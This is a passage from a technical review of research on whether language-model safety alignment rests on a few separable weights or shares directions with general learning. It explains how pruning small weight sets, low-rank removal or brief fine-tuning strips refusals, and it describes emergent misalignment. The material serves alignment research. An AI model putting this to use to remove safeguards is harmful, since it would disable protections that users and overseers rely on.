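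It is not obvious why arithmetic should protect knowledge of obscure facts. Both reference sets may protect something more general, such as the readiness to answer a question directly instead of refusing. Palit and colleagues found a similar effect in a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of the old facts. If refusal training works similarly, OGPSA may mostly be preventing a shared shift that hides many abilities at once. Nobody has tested this for safety training, and the UltraFeedback result shows that not every reference set has the protective effect.

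The protected directions also have to be updated during training. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.0%, barely above the 0.8% of unprotected fine-tuning. Refreshing them every 30 steps gave 3.6%. For DPO, they refreshed them every 5 steps.

The theory cannot explain all of the results. With DPO alone, OGPSA raised Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks from 63.6% to 72.6% but reduced Llama's from 97.7% to 85.9%. To first order, a projected gradient can only lower the safety loss more slowly than the full gradient, so Qwen's improvement must have another cause.

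Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a similar projection in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and learns from their scores. They base the constraint on the model's internal activity instead of gradients, running general tasks through the original model and collecting the inputs to a weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the updated weight matrix gives the same outputs on those inputs.

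Unlike OGPSA's first-order condition, this one holds for a step of any size. It is approximate in practice, because few directions have exactly zero activity and Niu and colleagues treat those below a small threshold as unused. They report almost no loss on seven tests of general ability and better safety than existing methods, using only 40% of the available safety data. Their method never computes a utility gradient, so it can protect an ability without anyone knowing whether the two objectives were in conflict.

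## The case that safety rests on a small, separable set of weights

Some researchers think that a model's safe behaviour depends on a small number of weights that do little else. This would help explain why safety erodes so easily, since further training would only have to disturb those few weights. The claim is about parameter overlap rather than gradient conflict, because it concerns which weights the finished behaviour relies on, regardless of the direction in which training changes them. The founding study is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 3% figure that Springer and colleagues cite. It covered only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, which are now several generations old, but later work has tested the idea on newer models.

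### Scoring every weight twice

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how much a loss would change if a given weight were zero. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they used a first-order Taylor expansion. Zeroing a weight W changes it by −W, which changes the loss by about −W · ∂L/∂W. The importance score is the size of that change, averaged over a set of examples:

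I(W) = average of |W · ∇L|

Here L is the negative log-probability of the example's response, so it is high when the model is unlikely to give that response. The score comes from SNIP, a method for shrinking networks by deleting the weights that matter least.

They calculated the score once on harmful requests paired with refusals, to measure safety, and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, to measure utility. They then took the weights with the highest safety scores and dropped any that also ranked near the top for utility, a step called the set difference. The remaining weights should matter only for safety.

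The toy model shows what the set difference keeps. Suppose that its four weights are 1, 0.5, 2 and 0.1, and that each dataset has a single example:

| Parameter | Weight | Safety gradient | Safety score | Utility gradient | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |

The top two weights for safety are the first and second, and the top two for utility are the first and third, so the set difference contains only the second. The first weight matters six times as much to safety as the second, but it is excluded because it is also in the top two for utility. "Safety-critical" weights, in this sense, are therefore not necessarily the ones that matter most to safety.

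The fourth weight has low scores because it is close to zero. Its gradients are large and opposed, so training on either objective would readily move it and harm the other objective. The score estimates the effect of deleting a weight, which can be very different from the effect of training it.

In well-aligned models, the gradients of individual refusals can be nonzero even where their average is zero. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging means the score can still identify important weights when a dot product of gradients would not. However, the score does not distinguish weights that support refusals from weights that work against them.

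### The low-rank version

Wei and colleagues looked for directions as well as single weights. A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector. They ran the safety examples through the model and collected the inputs to W during the model's responses as the columns of a matrix X. A singular value decomposition of WX gives perpendicular output directions, ordered by how much of the output lies along each. Let the columns of U be the first r of these directions. Then Π = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an output that lies along them. They prove that ΠW is the rank-r approximation to W that changes its outputs on those examples least.

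Doing this for both datasets gives two projections, Πˢ for safety and Πᵘ for utility. The part of the matrix that serves only safety is then:

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

The projection Πˢ keeps the outputs that matter for safety, and I − Πᵘ removes the part in directions that matter for utility. OGPSA similarly projects the capability component out of a safety gradient.

### What happened when they removed the isolated parts

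To test whether they had found the right weights, Wei and colleagues removed them. The model stopped refusing most harmful requests, and the same happened when they removed the directions they had isolated. The weights made up about 3% of the model, and the directions about 2.5% of the total (fewer than 100 out of 4,096 in the smaller model). These percentages aren't comparable, because changing even one direction can alter every weight in a matrix.

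General ability, measured as average accuracy on six sets of reasoning and reading questions, declined much less. Accuracy was 0.58 in the original 7B model and stayed above 0.5 when they removed the isolated weights. When they removed the top safety weights without first excluding those important for utility, it fell to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four. The model had therefore lost its general ability as well as its safety, which is good evidence that the weights most important to safety also support general ability.

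The successful separation looks less clean against the same baseline. The 7B models that lost most of their refusals scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so they lost between a quarter and a third of their accuracy above chance. Wei and colleagues call this a mild impact. The low-rank version kept more accuracy, scoring between 0.57 and 0.59, but those models still refused about a third of harmful requests in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues also searched over many cut-offs and reported the best trade-offs, which probably makes both results look slightly better than they are.

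Their measure of safety was also crude, because it counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as harmful, even incoherent text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this problem with a similar measure and relied on a classifier that detects specific, usable content. When they removed weights behind refusal in newer models, the models refused less and could still produce answers that the classifier counted as harmful. So the original result was probably not just an effect of incoherent output.

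### How much the two sets overlap

The *Jaccard index* measures the overlap between two sets A and B as the number of members they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's weights would share 0.25% of the weights and together cover 9.75%, which gives an index of about 0.026.

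Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-chat imply a Jaccard index of about 0.35 between the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for utility, which means about 52% of the top safety weights are also top utility weights. This overlap is far above chance, but chance is easy to exceed here because both scores include the size of the weight. Large weights therefore tend to rank highly on both lists even if the two gradients are unrelated.

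The overlap was lower in the MLP (feed-forward) layers, which process each position in the text separately, than in the attention layers, and the low-rank comparison gave the same pattern. If this holds in newer models, it matters that Cai and colleagues studied only attention heads, because they looked for conflict in the part of the network where safety and utility overlap most. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which found safety neurons by comparing internal activity, also reported heavy overlap with neurons for helpfulness.

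### Why finding the weights may not protect them

If safety depends on a few weights, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the 7B model's top safety weights and fine-tuning the rest on a handful of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model then complied with.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
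|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights made a real difference only with 10 examples. With 100, the model lost nearly all of its safety even when two-thirds of its weights were frozen, including all those with the highest safety scores. This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that fine-tuning erodes safety by overwriting a few critical weights.

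Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), which is not about safety, points out that all the layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared stream of activity, so training the other weights can still change the inputs to the frozen ones. The importance score ranks weights by the effect of deleting them, so it can miss small weights that training would change a lot, like the fourth weight in the toy model.

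Later experiments have had more success with freezing. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that freezing whole neurons (rows or columns of a weight matrix) preserved safety. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* reports a similar result. It sorts a model's components into those critical for safety, those critical for utility, those that serve both and those that are redundant.

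Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on news classification but trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. The success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 points when they trained a random 10%, and the model learned the task about equally well in both cases. The choice of which weights to freeze clearly matters. But this method freezes 90% of the model, so it doesn't show that protecting a small set is enough. The fine-tuning data also differed from the general instructions that Wei and colleagues used, and narrow tasks such as news classification may erode safety less.

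A second experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that a plausible way of finding the safety weights can fail. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers reduced safety less than removing the weights from the set difference. Information about harm is present almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that refusals depend on that head. The comparison puts the classifier method at some disadvantage, because removing a whole head is much less precise than removing selected weights.

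### Results on newer models

Qi and colleagues tested the localisation claim on Llama-3 and Qwen3. In the score, they replaced the weight's value with σ, the standard deviation of the weights, as an estimate of how far training might move the weight. They also replaced the loss with the average safety rating that a second model gives to the tested model's responses. They then added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest scores and measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded.

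| Model | No noise | Noise in a random 1% | Noise in the top 1% by the older score | Noise in the top 1% by the new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

This confirms that a small share of weights matters far more to safety than the rest, even in a model more than five times the size of the largest one Wei and colleagues tested, and that the older score missed many of these weights. The test did not exclude weights that also matter for utility, so it supports sparsity but not separability. The location of the critical weights also differed between models. In ordinary models, they were mostly in the middle layers, in the value matrices of the attention layers (which determine what information a head passes on) and in the MLPs. In Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts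 model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each piece of text, they were mostly in the late MLPs.

Qi and colleagues also trained only the top-scoring 1% of weights in models that had not yet had safety training. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the success rate of harmful requests on a second test set from 62.5% to 19.1%, while training a random 1% lowered it only to 55.6%. So the top-scoring weights seem to be good places to add safety, as well as places where damage removes it.

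The best evidence for separability comes from Orgad and colleagues, who reversed the original question and looked for the weights that let a model produce harmful answers once its refusals are bypassed. They kept the sign of W · ∇L to select only weights that support such answers, and again excluded those needed for utility. Removing at most about 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Across five additional kinds of attack, the reduction ranged from 32% to over 99%. General ability stayed largely intact, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

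Their controls address several doubts about the earlier work. Removing a random set of weights of the same size, in the same modules and with similar magnitudes, did not have the same effect. The method also failed to separate factual knowledge from the ability to produce harmful answers. When they targeted factual knowledge, the model lost both in rough proportion. This failure makes their positive result much more convincing, because a method that found a separable set for every ability could not test whether one exists.

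Safety training seems to create the separation, at least in part. In most of the original pretrained models, harmful answers and general ability declined together, while in the aligned versions harmful answers could be reduced with much less loss of ability. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through its stages of training and found that the weights became separable, beyond refusal alone, from preference training onwards. They acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general.

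They claim that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for most harmful answers, since a model with only those weights left does not work at all. Removing the weights did not erase the knowledge behind the answers, because brief fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored them. The facts in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiments were hidden in a similar way.

Orgad and colleagues applied the same approach to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They identified a sparse set of weights, removed them from the original model and fine-tuned it on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The model still learned the bad advice but became less misaligned on other subjects. Removing weights found with one kind of advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another, but removing the weights behind harmful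 answers did not. This is a stronger test than removal alone, because it checks a prediction about what training will do.

Other groups already use the idea to restore or extend safety. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) uses the same importance scores to choose which weights to put back after compression has made a vision-language model less safe. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits a small number of weights so that harmful requests in less widely used languages produce the same internal response as in English. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of such methods, still describes the concentration of safety in a few weights as a hypothesis. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues that some refusal behaviour may be modular, but that this doesn't make safety as a whole a removable filter.

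### Whether different data pick out the same weights

A real set of safety weights should not depend much on which harmful prompts the researchers used to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this on Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. They identified one set of weights from each of ten safety datasets, then divided the number of weights common to all ten sets by the number in at least one. For the |W · ∇L| score, this overlap was between 0.28 and 0.46. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after they excluded the weights needed for utility.

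They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. The first set of figures is weaker evidence against such a region than it looks, because an index across ten sets can be low even when the sets share most of their members. If ten sets of equal size have an index of 0.28, then between 30% and 80% of each set is common to all ten, compared with almost nothing by chance.

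The fall in the index after excluding utility weights is the more serious problem. Removing the same weights from all ten sets lowers the index only if those weights come disproportionately from the part the sets share. So the weights shared across safety datasets are disproportionately ones that are also needed for utility. The supposedly pure safety weights that remain depend much more on which safety dataset is used. Li and colleagues connect this with a study of weight-space directions that found no clear evidence of a subspace serving safety alone.

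The weights identified also depended on the subject of the prompts. When each dataset covered a single type of harm, datasets with more similar content produced more similar sets of weights, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 for the two weight-level scores tested. A developer who protected only the weights found with prompts about cybercrime might therefore miss some that matter for refusing requests about drugs.

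Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter less in practice. They selected weights using one type of harm, such as malware, and excluded any prompts that also involved the type they planned to test. Removing those weights still greatly reduced harmful answers of the other type. Li and colleagues compared which weights were in each set but did not test whether different sets had the same effect. Two sets could differ considerably, and removing either could still disable the same mechanism, because the sets share a few crucial weights or because damaging any one of several parts is enough.

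One comparison by Orgad and colleagues seems to show this happening. They removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, with similar effects on behaviour, and report that the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%. This figure is easy to misread because one set was about 2,600 times larger than the other. If it is a Jaccard index, like their other measures of overlap, it could not exceed about 0.04%, and 0.02% would mean that roughly half of the smaller set was inside the larger one.

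## The case that safety shares its directions with general learning

Other researchers doubt that any part of weight space is specific to safety. They think training of any kind works mostly through directions that change many behaviours at once, so a defence that protects or removes "safety directions" will also restrict ordinary learning. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view, with four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. It challenges defences such as Safe LoRA, which use the weight change from alignment to identify the directions that control safety.

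### Building a candidate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues subtract a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, one matrix at a time, to get the alignment update Δ. They then apply singular value decomposition to Δ, whereas Wei and colleagues applied it to a matrix of outputs. The columns of Uₖ are the k output directions along which alignment changed the matrix most. They span the candidate safety subspace, and Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ projects other updates onto it.

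The *energy-kept ratio* measures how much of an update T survives the projection:

E(T) = ‖PₖT‖² / ‖T‖²

Here ‖T‖² is the sum of the squared entries of T. Suppose the alignment update is a 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its top output direction is the first output, so with k = 1 the projection keeps the first row of any other update and sets the second to zero. An update with rows (1, 2) and (2, 0) keeps 5/9 of its energy, or about 56%, compared with an average of half for a random update.

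Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the resulting weight change reflects more than safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore built a second candidate by fine-tuning the base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with harmful and harmless answers. They also used two random controls. One draws k directions at random from the alignment update's singular vectors, and the other takes the top k singular vectors of a random matrix.

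### The same directions help mathematics and harm

If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful training should move a model along them more than harmless training does. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The energy-kept ratio rose linearly with the number of directions kept. It was the same for harmless and harmful updates, and for the alignment subspace and both controls. Neither kind of training moved the models disproportionately along the directions that alignment had changed most.

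The effects on behaviour did differ between subspaces. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions and discarding the rest of the update. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K after useful training. The harm score is the average rating, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to responses to harmful requests after harmful training.

| Model | Maths: aligned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Full update | Harm: aligned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Full update |
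|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 21% | 16% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

For the same energy, the top directions usually had more effect than random ones, whether the training was useful or harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions. Restricting training to them, or excluding them from training, would control how much behaviour changes but not whether it changes for better or worse.

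Their claim that the top directions amplify both behaviours equally is stronger than their numbers support. On Llama-2-7B, the top quarter produced 40% of the full gain in mathematics, against 30% for a random quarter. For harm, the figures were 36% and 10%. In four of the five models (narrowly in one), choosing the top directions over random ones added a larger share of the full effect for harm than for mathematics. The mathematics scores are too coarse for this to be strong evidence, since the full gain was only 7 to 11 points in three of the models. But a modest part of the alignment update could still be specific to safety.

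The second candidate subspace showed the same pattern on the two Llama models, but it is weaker evidence because the safety training used to derive it had little effect. That training lowered the harm rating of the Llama-2-7B base model from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. A subspace taken from that update may contain little about safety because the model learned little about safety.

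### Removing the directions from a mixed update

Ponkshe and colleagues ran a more realistic test of whether the projection can remove the harmful part of an update. They trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then subtracted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. As they removed more directions, mathematics performance and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematics performance faster than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness by a similar amount.

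The numbers behind this are harder to interpret, because the caption of the paper's results table describes keeping directions rather than removing them. The scores also rise with the fraction, as they would if the fraction were the share kept. On that reading, keeping the top half of the directions in Llama-2-7B preserved 50% of the gain in mathematics and 31% of the added harm. Keeping a random half preserved 60% and 26%, which is slightly better on both counts. In Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the top half preserved only about 14% of the gain in mathematics but 45% of the added harm. The gain and the harm therefore did not fall in a fixed proportion, but these figures give no evidence that the alignment directions are good ones to remove.

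The evidence against the defence is the comparison with random directions. A joint decline alone is not surprising, because shrinking an update in any way tends to weaken everything the model learned from it. Ponkshe and colleagues also checked that the projections had not damaged the models in general. For the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU stayed within about a point, and the models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't separate safety from learning either.

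### Which updates resemble each other

These tests do not rule out a safety subspace outside the top directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing pairs of updates. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training both change safety, though in opposite ways, so their updates should share directions that the update from mathematics training lacks.

Their measure is *Mode Subspace Overlap* (MSO). For each update, they take the smallest number of output directions that holds a chosen share of its energy. Let the k₁ directions of one update be the columns of Q₁, and the k₂ directions of the other the columns of Q₂. Then:

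MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

MSO is 0 when every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 when the span of one set equals or contains the span of the other.

Two random subspaces also overlap. In a space of d dimensions, a direction has on average k₂/d of its squared length in a random subspace of k₂ dimensions. Adding this up over k₁ directions gives k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives a chance level for MSO of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, two random planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, and their average MSO is 2/3.

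Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. The alignment and harmful updates, whose overlap should have revealed a safety subspace, were never the most similar pair in any layer of any of the five models. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, the useful update was closest to the safety update. They repeated the weight-space experiments on a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with direct preference optimisation and got the same result.

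Ranking pairs this way has two problems. First, the chance level depends on how many directions each update needs, and a fair ranking would have to allow for that. With d = 4,096, an update needing 40 directions has a chance overlap of 0.10 with one needing 400, but 0.20 with one needing 800. Second, the useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, quite different post-training. Some of the similarity between the useful and harmful updates may come from this shared history. That explanation fits the safety-tuned models less well, because their safety and harmful data came from the same source and still did not produce the closest pair.

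Like the other overlap measures, MSO ignores sign, so it cannot show whether two updates push the model the same way along the directions they share.

The overlap may also be only slightly above chance. If the main directions of two updates overlapped heavily, the energy-kept ratio should also have been clearly above its random controls, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference. The behavioural results therefore support the claim that the updates share directions better than the geometry does.

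### Overlap in the model's internal activity

Updates could share directions even if harmful prompts produced a distinctive pattern of activity inside the model. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activity at the last generated token for 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. Measured by MSO, activity for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than would be expected by chance, and sometimes more than activity for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The result also held at earlier tokens and when the mathematics prompts were replaced with harmless prompts designed to test for refusals.

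This is the weakest of the four experiments, because MSO can be high even when harmful and harmless instructions are easy to tell apart. Wei and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish them using a single attention head. If two sets of prompts share 99 of their 100 main directions, their MSO is at least 0.99, yet the remaining direction could separate them perfectly.

Other work has found directions in a model's activations that play a clear role in safety. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) analysed how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama-3-8B. One dominant direction governed refusals, and several smaller ones corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

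Ponkshe and colleagues agree that, in a given model and layer, pushing the activations along one direction can switch refusals on or off, but they deny that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports both halves of that position. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and it can make the model easier to attack as a side effect. The paper isolates the component of each steering vector that causes this side effect, but the component differs between behaviours. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with a sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the components from three other behaviours reduced that rise to 4.7 points, and removing a component learned for the sycophancy vector itself eliminated it.

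### How safety weights can be sparse and safety directions shared

Wei and colleagues identified the weights that a finished model's refusals depend on, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured the direction in which weights move during training. This difference could reconcile their seemingly contradictory results. Refusals could depend on a few weights in the finished model even if nearly every kind of training disturbs those weights or changes the inputs they receive. That would also explain why freezing the safety weights did so little to protect Llama-2 from fine-tuning on 100 examples.

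The two studies also treat utility differently. Wei and colleagues excluded weights that ranked highly for utility, so their set was bound to look fairly specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment had changed them, without excluding any, and the largest changes may well come from learning to follow instructions. Their experiments are good evidence against using the alignment update to locate safety directions, but weaker evidence that no method could find them. Wei and colleagues' low-rank version, which removed the utility directions first, did find output directions that refusals needed.

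A projection like Pₖ can also fail to isolate a scattered set of weights. In the 2×2 example, suppose refusals depend only on the top-left and bottom-right weights. Those two weights are half of the matrix, but they lie in different rows, so no projection onto a single output direction can preserve changes to both. The only Pₖ that does so keeps the entire update. The same problem arises in a real matrix if the weights that matter are 3% of the total and are scattered over every row. Those weights could be crucial to refusals without forming a small subspace of the kind Ponkshe and colleagues tested.

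Li and colleagues identified different safety weights when they used different safety datasets. From this and the finding of Ponkshe and colleagues, they suggest that safety emerges from high-impact parts of the model that also serve other purposes. Their results for whole neurons fit this well. The neurons common to all ten safety datasets made up 48% to 62% of those identified with any one dataset. Excluding neurons needed for utility reduced the shared portion to between 14% and 19%. They also suggest that other neurons may take over when a safety region is frozen, which would make any fixed region look less important than it was.

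An experiment could separate the two readings by training a model on a mixture of useful and harmful data, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, then undoing the update only at the weights that Wei and colleagues' method selects. The control would undo an equally large part of the update at random weights of similar importance to utility. For the same loss of mathematical ability, harmfulness should fall much further than in the control if safety has weights of its own, and about as far if it shares weights with general learning. The experiment undoes the update after training because freezing the weights beforehand lets the rest of the model adapt around them.

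The same experiment should include the best available subspace, not just the top directions of the alignment update. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026), which is about forgetting in general, gives a way to find one. It scores each direction v by the ratio of its benefit for a new task to the damage it risks to old abilities:

γ(v) = (vᵀC₁v) / (vᵀC₂v)

The directions with the highest ratios solve C₁v = γC₂v, a standard linear algebra problem in which the matrix C₁ is estimated from data for the new task and C₂ from data for the old abilities. With safety data in C₁ and utility data in C₂, the method would search directly for directions that affect safety a lot and utility very little. Some directions will always have the highest ratios, so the test is whether they still affect safety much more than utility on new prompts and new tasks. If the weights pass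 this test and the directions fail, safety is sparse but not low-dimensional. If both fail, the case that safety shares mechanisms with general learning becomes much stronger.

### Work that claims to isolate safety directions

Several groups report defences that depend on safety directions being at least partly separable. These defences often achieve good safety results, but those results don't necessarily show that the directions are specific to safety.

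*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the alignment update as a reference direction for fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B, harmful updates were almost at right angles to this direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. The method therefore penalises any part of a fine-tuning update that departs from the alignment direction. In the default setting, an average of 4.1% of outputs were unsafe, against 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of task accuracy. But the paper's table of cosines does not include benign updates. If those are also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, the penalty restricts useful learning as much as harmful learning.

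Later tests suggest that it sometimes does. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with and without AsFT. AsFT cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 5.3% but also cut accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%, which is the trade-off Ponkshe and colleagues predict. The trade-off did not appear on Qwen2.5-7B, where AsFT slightly improved accuracy and left safety about the same. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, test a method that preserves a subspace chosen for its sensitivity to safety. On Llama-2, they report a lower harmful score than with AsFT (3.6% against 14.4%) and higher GSM8K accuracy (28% against 26%).

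Kim and colleagues accept that safety and task learning are mixed in the original weights, but argue that a change of coordinates can separate them. They run harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model, find the main directions of the inputs to each weight matrix, and rewrite the matrix in terms of those directions. They then freeze the 10% of new coefficients with the largest safety gradients and train the rest. In one test, attacks on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B succeeded 53.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.4% after fine-tuning with half of the original weights frozen, and 14.7% with 10% of the new coefficients frozen.

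Their ablation study makes the new coordinates look less important. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing important weights in the original coordinates reduced attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing the coordinates reduced it only slightly further, to 6.9%, and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right weights to freeze, as the sparse view would predict. Freezing 1% of the new coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, which could mean that safety is concentrated in very few of them. It could also mean that the change of coordinates itself alters training, since optimisers such as Adam treat each coordinate separately.

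Another sparse method, the neuron-based training of Zhao and colleagues, did worse in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 54.4% of the time with this method, against 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, so protecting a supposed safety region can evidently fail badly.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored the safety of damaged models by training them on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and the repair reduced this to zero. In models that had also learned a useful task, performance on that task hardly changed. They attribute these results to the structure of the safety gradient, whose top 20 singular directions held 86% to 95% of its energy in each of four models. The gradient of one example also overlapped heavily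 with the average over many safety examples, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a measure much like MSO. They add that the safety gradient's main directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training.

The repair is impressive, but the explanation needs a comparison with utility gradients, and their figures for energy and overlap don't include one. For any weight matrix, the gradient of one example is a sum with one term per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. A short answer to a geography question would also have a low-rank gradient. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including many of the same people, make the comparison in a related paper, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They report that utility gradients span a broader space than safety gradients and that the two often conflict. Their defence removes the part of each fine-tuning gradient that opposes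 the safety directions, and they report that it preserves nearly all of the original safety as well as performance on the task. These results challenge the shared view more directly, though a narrow safety gradient could still lie entirely within directions that other tasks use.

The success of Sun and colleagues' projection method is easier to reconcile with shared directions. The method removed at most two directions from each safety gradient, which has billions of dimensions, so safety training could continue almost unhindered even if it shared many directions with general learning.

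*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a search might miss a real safety subspace. It assumes that a model's activity is a sparse mixture of concepts, which outnumber the dimensions, so their directions interfere. Under that assumption, the paper proves that a search in the raw activity has an error that cannot be eliminated, while a sparse autoencoder can make the error as small as desired. If real models fit this assumption, failing to find a safety subspace in the raw activity is only weak evidence that none exists. But the proof also assumes that some concepts are specific to safety, which is part of what is in dispute.

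### Reading a high or low overlap

Given the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, a high parameter overlap between safety and utility may show only that some directions affect every behaviour. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that networks trained on unrelated tasks often share a small set of main directions, based on about 500 image models, 50 versions of Llama-3-8B and other networks. If safety and algebra overlap no more than two ordinary tasks do, a developer has no reason to expect an unusually large alignment tax.

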